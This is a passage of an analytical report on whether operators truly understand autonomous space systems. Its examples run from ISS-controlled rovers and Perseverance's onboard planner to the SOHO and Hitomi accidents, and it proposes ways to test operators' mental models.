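These tests used real astronauts and real delays, but very few participants. In NASA's Surface Telerobotics test in 2013, Chris Cassidy, Luca Parmitano and Karen Nyberg operated the K10 rover in California from the International Space Station. The test simulated part of a mission in which an astronaut near the Moon uses a rover to set up a radio telescope on the far side. According to Robohub's *Astronaut on International Space Station successfully controls K10 rover on Earth*, NASA wanted to show that a crew member could control a rover interactively despite a short delay, work out how one person could do so with little help from the ground, and characterize the operator's workload and situation awareness.

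NASA planned to use SAGAT to measure operators' situation awareness, including what they expected to happen next, which comes closer to measuring a mental model than a trust questionnaire does. But three astronauts with a total of 10.5 hours of crew time are too small a sample to estimate how common a misunderstanding is. NASA compared the sessions with its earlier ground simulations, and any difference could have come from the operators, the delay or the conditions on the station.

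The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency went further towards autonomy with SUPVIS Justin, in which astronauts on the station directed a humanoid robot through maintenance work on a mock Martian solar farm in Germany. The astronaut chose tasks on a tablet and the robot worked out the movements. DLR's *SUPVIS Justin* describes the robot and operator as sharing the information needed to handle objects. Both work from the same description of a solar panel, for instance, but that doesn't give the astronaut a model of how the robot plans.

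In August 2017 Paolo Nespoli completed two sets of tasks in what Leidner (2017) calls challenging conditions, and the system ran more smoothly from the second set on. All About Circuits' *DLR Lab Builds on Future Robotic Space Capabilities* reports that two more astronauts, Jack Fischer and Randy Bresnik, then completed the tests without any training, and attributes this to the intuitive interface.

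That result is impressive as a test of the interface, but success may not have required much understanding. In the project's control concept, mission control keeps a list of authorized actions and filters it by the objects present, the geometry and the context. An operator who never sees an unsuitable command doesn't need to know why it is unsuitable. Ground personnel preparing a Triton flyby can't rely on such a filter, because they must choose the spacecraft's goals before anyone knows which situation it will meet.

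The SUPVIS Justin sessions are hard to compare because DLR intended to improve the interface and make the tasks harder each time, as IEEE Spectrum's *ISS Astronauts Operating Remote Robots Show Future of Planetary Exploration* reports. This is a good way to find a system's limits, but a later astronaut's success could reflect the better interface or the astronaut's own skill. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (2019) says that leaving detailed planning to the robot significantly reduces the astronaut's workload, citing earlier work with robots operated on Earth.

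Surface Avatar, the successor, ran from 2022 to 2025 and let astronauts switch between steering a robot directly and giving it tasks. In the last session, in July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots from the station. The researchers deliberately jammed one leg of Bert, a four-legged robot, and Kim had to help rescue the robot, according to *Who's a good robot dog?*. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) calls this the most challenging experiment in the series and says Kim succeeded.

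The jammed leg, like the camera reset in JPL's role-play, was a planted fault with a known explanation. Kim could see the robot's surroundings and act on his diagnosis during the session, so a rescue may have been possible even after a wrong first guess. His success is therefore good evidence that he could recover from the fault, but weaker evidence that he understood it immediately. *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a Robotic Team* reports the crew's feedback on the approach's effectiveness, which is useful to designers but is another measure of opinion.

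Designers working with DLR have also built a page that guides astronauts through possible reasons why the robot's planner failed. It is one of the few attempts in this area to explain a planner to its user. In tests, the page and a second prototype improved the user experience and reduced workload compared with the existing interface. Neither result shows whether people understood the planner better.

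### From students and crews to a flight team

Students lack the knowledge and habits of flight controllers, so an experiment with students can't show how much a display would help controllers. A display that helps students might add nothing for controllers, as the HERA result suggests, or it might help controllers more by correcting a habit that students don't have.

The setting can also change the result. *Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) had the same seven people use a language-model assistant in ordinary surroundings and at a simulated Mars station in the desert. The study measured user experience, but its design could also separate the effects of isolation and expertise, which the two Daphne-AT studies could not.

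Findings from live contact are harder to apply when communication is delayed by hours. An astronaut who expects a robot to turn left and sees it turn right can stop it, so a poor mental model wastes a few seconds. On a Neptune flyby, the same mistake can ruin the observation. Studies with live contact mostly test whether people can notice and correct a misunderstanding, which ground personnel cannot do during a flyby.

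The findings on trust and explanations probably carry over, because they concern how people use advice. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human–AI teaming, reports from research on adaptive autonomous teammates that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as autonomy increases. It also cites work on distributed space missions, in which resilient teams recovered faster from disruptions by adapting how they coordinated and better matching their trust to the system.

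The benefit of proactive robots probably does not carry over to a spacecraft at Neptune. The robots asked a person a question and waited for the answer, which the spacecraft can't do during a flyby. Its operators have to decide beforehand what the planner should do if a tube, a camera or a battery fails.

The spaceship simulation could test that with few changes. Participants would set the robots' priorities before the trial, predict which tubes the robots would repair, and leave them to work alone. Afterwards, participants would receive an incomplete log and explain what had happened. The researchers could compare participants who had seen many simulated trials beforehand with those who had seen one.

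## Checking operators' understanding in flight missions

Flight teams learn how onboard software behaves by working with it, often for years, and some have published accounts of what surprised them. Role-play can't match that experience. But teams keep records to run the spacecraft, so they write down what the software did and which problems people reported, and almost never what each operator had expected.

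### Remote Agent and Earth Observing-1

In May 1999 NASA let an experimental planner called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. During the experiment, the ion engine stayed on after its planned shut-off time. The team took back control and found that two parts of the software were each waiting for the other, a timing error that had never occurred in ground tests. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a shorter run a few days later. The team noticed the fault because they knew when the engine should stop, which is easy to know when there is only one short plan.

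Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, used a planner for much longer. From 2003, its team gradually added software that searched new images for events such as eruptions and floods, then rescheduled the satellite to look again. The software ran until the mission ended in 2017. The team relied heavily on testing whole scenarios. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the developers of the planner on NASA's Perseverance rover did less scenario testing, mostly testing individual functions and drawing on hundreds of plans that had already run on Mars.

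### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

Rover missions accepted software that picks targets long before software that schedules a rover's day. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, recount that engineers proposed both for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity in 2007. The project approved the target selector, AEGIS, but turned down the scheduler. AEGIS went into use in 2010, then on Curiosity in 2016 and on Perseverance in 2022.

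With AEGIS, scientists specify the kind of rock they want, and the software detects features in an image, ranks them and works out where to point the instrument (JPL, 2023). Raymond Francis and colleagues reported on Curiosity's early use of AEGIS in *Science Robotics* in 2017. Over about 2.5 kilometres of driving, it chose the material the scientists most wanted 93 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 24 percent without intelligent targeting.

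This is a rare measurement of how well onboard software carried out people's intent. It doesn't show that the scientists could have predicted which rock AEGIS would choose. They had little need to, because a wrong expectation lost them one measurement, and they could see the chosen rock in the next set of images and adjust their request.

### Keep-out zones and self-driving

Perseverance's drivers, called rover planners, send it waypoints and mark keep-out zones. In its standard self-driving mode, the rover maps the ground from stereo images and finds its own way around hazards and keep-out zones. In guarded mode, it assesses the ground the same way but stops at an obstacle. In unguarded mode, it follows the path from Earth and ignores any map it has made.

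*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mars rover had driven more than 42 kilometres by 11 December 2025 and did over 90 percent of its driving autonomously. However, the paper's breakdown by mode lists 75 percent as standard self-driving and 23 percent as unguarded driving. Team members who quote different figures could easily have different ideas of how much the rover decides for itself.

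Engineers use a tool called Caspian to find out why the rover took a particular path. Castano and colleagues describe it as a 3D display of the paths the rover computed, the terrain height and the places the software classed as dangerous. An engineer who expected the rover to pass to the left of a rock can see whether the software had classed the ground there as dangerous.

One of the biggest surprises during Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater in 2024 came on a slope called Summerland Trail. The team expected it to be simple because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before, but the soil was much looser and many drives ended in faults. Everyone had shared the same wrong model of the ground. The rover stopped safely each time, so the team could correct the model and find a firmer route.

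Soon afterwards the steering motors began to fault on easy ground. Engineers traced the faults to settings they had changed to prevent a different fault. The change had stopped the software from monitoring the motors' movement after the controller released them. The team's mental model of the software was wrong, and testing the change only against the fault it was meant to prevent would not have exposed the error.

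One episode is better evidence of understanding because the rover planners gave a reason for expecting a drive to be safe, which is more informative than a safe drive alone. On featureless ground, the rover's cameras could not find enough detail to measure how far it had moved, and the resulting faults stopped two drives. The planners switched off the standard protection and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the mechanical design that the rover could free itself even after 20 metres of driving without progress, and they judged the ground to be firm. The measurements resumed after 26 metres.

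A team can lose that kind of knowledge when the people who hold it leave. Twenty-five members of the robotic operations team, equal to 53 percent of it, left during the period that Maimone and colleagues cover, and because of budget cuts the mission replaced only 40 percent of them.

### Two drives planned by AI on the ground

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that generative AI had produced on Earth. According to NASA, the team used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse orbital images and slope data, identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and lay out a continuous route. Human planners normally do this work. The engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. R&D World reports that NASA and Anthropic estimate the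 method halves route-planning time.

When the AI runs on the ground, people can inspect the whole route before the rover moves. The simulation is good evidence that the commands were compatible with the flight software, but it can't show whether the rover planners understood why the model chose that route or could have spotted a bad waypoint. To test that, the mission could insert a few bad waypoints into practice routes and count how many the planners find.

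### What Perseverance's onboard planner decides

Perseverance's onboard planner has controlled the rover's daily schedule since 5 October 2023. JPL uses the name Simple Planner for the planner and its ground tools. People still choose every activity and write its command sequences.

| Decision | What people specify | What the rover decides |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Earliest and latest start, and a cutoff | The actual start time |
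| Order | Which activities must follow others or must not overlap | The order of the rest |
| Heating and sleep | Which mechanisms an activity needs warm | When to wake, heat and sleep |
| Spare capacity | Priorities, and which activities are optional | Whether an optional activity fits |

*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sol with science observations followed by a drive. Under the old system, the observations started at 11:54 and the drive at 13:12. If the observations took their expected 53 minutes, the rover would sit idle for 25 minutes. Under the new system, people give the observations a window from 11:30 to 13:30 and require the drive to come after them. The drive can start as soon as the observations have finished and the drive motors are warm.

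The planner builds a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends early or late, and at regular intervals. Chien's later conference talk titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026) gives an average of 16 revisions a day.

### Tools for predicting and explaining the schedule

Operators enter the time windows and other constraints in COCPIT, a planning tool. Copilot then schedules the activities on the ground with the same underlying algorithms as the rover and generates the plan file for uplink. If an activity doesn't fit, Crosscheck shows why, along with the steps Copilot took to build the schedule. SSim, which is built from real flight software modules, simulates the sol from the rover's latest telemetry and checks the plan file itself.

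After the sol, operators receive an "as-run" copy of the plan, with the times changed to match what the rover did. They can compare it with the ground schedule in the format they used for planning.

The developers recognized early on that users' trust was crucial, because earlier rover missions had made little use of automated scheduling (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020). *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization* (Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reported preliminary results suggesting that showing operators how execution might vary made them more confident and more likely to adopt the scheduler. Like JPL's role-plays, the study measured operators' confidence, not the accuracy of their understanding.

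The mission also gave up its early intention, described by Hazelrig and colleagues, to simulate "the multiverse" of possible futures for each plan and head off bad outcomes. The team now simulates the most likely case and responds to problems when they occur. This works because the constraints leave few ways for a sol to unfold. The team doesn't allow a plan in which a drive might turn into a drilling day.

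That makes the planner much easier to understand, but it also limits what can be learned from Perseverance about more ambitious missions. Operators who can predict a shifted start time might still be poor at predicting when a spacecraft flying by Triton will switch from mapping to observing a plume.

### Crawl, walk, run

JPL gave the planner control in small steps, an approach Waldram (2025) calls "crawl, walk, run" (*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). In mid-2023 the planner controlled the real rover for about 30 minutes, running dummy activities that moved nothing. A second test added communication, sleep and heating, and a third gave it a full sol of real work.

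When regular use began in October, the mission allowed activities to start early or late but kept their order fixed. Waldram compares this stage to an accordion. Operators knew the order of the day and had to learn only how the times might move. Later the mission let the planner reorder activities, lengthen drives and add optional observations. The mission began using the last of the desired capabilities in May 2024.

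Over 150 staff attended a "flight school" of seven sessions with more than ten hours of material, and teams practised writing constraints in a series of exercises. In August 2023 the mission held a two-week rehearsal with flight-like staffing and a high-fidelity test rover. The real rover's mission continued during the rehearsal, and teams had to plan on their days off.

One objective of that rehearsal was for staff to understand how the rover would execute their plans and how to interpret the results. Waldram marks this objective as met but gives no test or score. Understanding was the hardest objective to judge by watching people work, since others, such as handing control from one plan to the next, had a visible result.

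For about the first six months, an expert in the planner's behaviour sat with both the uplink and downlink teams. This role, called the OBP Chair, resembles JPL's proposed autonomy engineer, but the mission designed it to be temporary and passed its duties to other engineers, which is a sensible way to avoid depending on one person. It is harder to tell from a staffing chart whether those engineers also gained the expert's knowledge of the planner.

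### Objections and a way back

Connell and colleagues say that winning agreement and trust was often harder than building the software. The team prepared messages assuring scientists that they still controlled the content of their activities and when the rover could run them, that the new system would not degrade science, and that the power savings justified the upheaval. These assurances suggest that scientists had worried about these points.

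Some engineers doubted that the planner could handle the riskiest work. Hazelrig and colleagues quote one prediction: "you'll never do Sampling with OBP, too complex and risky". The rover first collected a rock sample with the planner about a week after regular use began.

The mission also wrote down its criteria for returning to the old system, which covered long planning shifts, too many workarounds, gaps in command checking and any odd thermal behaviour. None addressed whether operators could predict the planner. Long shifts might have revealed confusion indirectly, but a team can also plan quickly because nobody has noticed a misunderstanding.

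### A planner that is less clever than people expect

Experienced operators expected the rover to use energy sensibly, and some of its choices surprised them. For example, if a drive may start at any time between 09:00 and 14:00, a person might wait until noon because the motors need more heating in the cold morning. The planner usually starts the drive as early as it can. It places activities one at a time and never revises an earlier placement, which saves scarce computing time but can waste energy.

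Hazelrig and colleagues write that operators may be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. To address this, they taught people that an activity will start as early as its window allows nine times out of ten, and added a ground tool that chooses better windows. The nine-in-ten rule is a useful mental model because it is short and anyone can check it against the next day's telemetry.

Other surprises were harder to prepare operators for. The rover's heating software contains workarounds that operators can't see, so its behaviour sometimes seemed physically impossible. Three different power models were in use, and the team had still not reconciled them by March 2025, so an operator could learn one perfectly and still predict the wrong battery level.

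Narrow start windows caused another problem. If heating took longer than expected, the activity could miss its latest start and the planner would drop it. Now, when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier and makes the rover warm up sooner. Hazelrig and colleagues preferred this to training the whole team in the details of the software's behaviour, and they called such training a nightmare.

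They were probably right, since people planning against a deadline can't keep every such rule in mind. But each automatic fix adds something the operator didn't decide. Someone who doesn't know about helper activities may wonder why the rover woke so early and look for a fault.

### What three years of plans can prove

The planner is now in routine use. Chien counted 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025, and more than 700 sols by December. By early 2025, the mission had gone back to the old system only for software updates, recovery from safe mode, and solar conjunction, when the Sun interrupts communication. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, published at the end of October 2026 by three of the planner's developers (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly since the switch. Aerospace America's *First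 autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found science productivity rose by more than 10 percent. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover broke the record for distance driven on another world on 11 October, after more than 45 kilometres.

These results show that the planner works and that the team can work with it. Chien makes the stronger claim that the small number of anomalies validates operators' trust. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. Only six of the 25 involved activities that failed, and the team caught far more problems on the ground than on the rover.

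The low number of problem reports supports relying on the planner, but it is weak evidence that operators understand it. Operators file a report when they notice a problem. An operator who wrongly thinks the rover delayed an image to save power, when it was waiting for a heater, has no reason to report anything if the image arrives. Operators may also not report a weak subsystem if the planner works around it.

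In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully. Operators who relied on the ground power model would have expected fewer successes, because the model is deliberately cautious. An operator who always predicted success would have been right 96 percent of the time, so researchers would learn more by asking operators which activities would be dropped and why.

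Before each downlink, one operator could predict whether a particular optional activity ran, or which of two activities came first. The team could then check the prediction against the as-run plan, which the mission already produces. Asking one question per plan would have produced 384 predictions over 384 plans. Many would have come from the same few people, but they would have covered far more situations than a three-day role-play. The team could also use them to see whether new staff learn to predict as accurately as the people they replace.

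### Who else has adopted the tools

JPL's Neptune tools grew partly out of COCPIT, Copilot and Crosscheck, but Perseverance's success doesn't validate the newer designs. JPL says the newer tools could inform several kinds of mission, including landers on Europa and Venus and fast flybys of small bodies. Its project page doesn't list any mission that has adopted the full set.

The lunar project CADRE comes closest to checking operators' understanding in flight, through its early use of the Task Network tool. CADRE's operators give the rovers a shared goal, such as exploring an area, and the rovers divide the work among themselves. Operators therefore have to predict the group's behaviour as well as each rover's. But the early use took place at the laboratory that built the tool, in preparation for flight, so it can't show how well operators understand the rovers on the Moon.

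### SOHO: the wrong gyroscope

The clearest published evidence of what operators believed comes from accidents, because investigators reconstruct those beliefs afterwards. SOHO, a solar observatory run by the European Space Agency and NASA, had no onboard planner, but its software could take over in an emergency and point it at the Sun. On 24 and 25 June 1998, its operators spent several hours trying to recover from such an emergency, then lost contact with the spacecraft. The joint investigation board's report lets readers compare what the operators believed with the state the spacecraft was in.

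| Stage | State of the spacecraft | What the operators believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the emergency | A revised procedure had left gyroscope A, which the emergency software used to control roll, switched off | Gyroscope A was available |
| First emergency | Gyroscope B, which watched for excessive roll, was on the wrong setting and read 20 times too high | B's setting was wrong, which was correct, and they fixed it |
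| Second emergency | The software relied on A and fired thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist. The spacecraft began to spin, and B measured this correctly | A and B disagreed, so B must be faulty |
| Loss of contact | Operators had taken B out of use, and the spin grew until SOHO lost its orientation and power | The recovery was under way |

Either gyroscope could have caused the disagreement between them. Gyroscope A showed almost no roll, as a stopped gyroscope would. Gyroscope B had just caused a false alarm, which may have made it easier to blame. Agreement within the team would not have helped, because the whole recovery was based on the same wrong belief.

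The board concluded that confirming at any point whether gyroscope A was spinning would have prevented the loss. Predicting how much the thrusters should fire would also have helped. If B was faulty and the spacecraft was steady, its thrusters should have fired little, so continued firing would have been evidence against that explanation. Engineers regained contact in August and returned SOHO to service later that year.

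### Hitomi: untested parameters

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, broke apart on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. It had just turned towards a new target when its software wrongly estimated that it was still rotating, at about 20 degrees an hour. The software tried to cancel this rotation using the spinning wheels that controlled the satellite's direction, and so made the satellite rotate. The star tracker could have corrected the estimate, but the software rejected its readings because they differed too much from the estimate. Operators expected the satellite to be pointing steadily at its target.

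Hitomi then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Weeks earlier, operators had sent it incorrect thruster settings meant to account for a change in its shape. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until parts of it broke off. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, found that nobody had tested the new settings in a simulator before they were sent.

Comparing the estimated orientation with an independent measurement, such as the direction of the Sun, would have revealed the false rotation if a person or program had made the comparison in time. Simulating a switch to safe mode would have revealed the thruster error weeks before it mattered, but only with the exact settings file. A simulation that used the values the operators meant to send would have shown a normal recovery.
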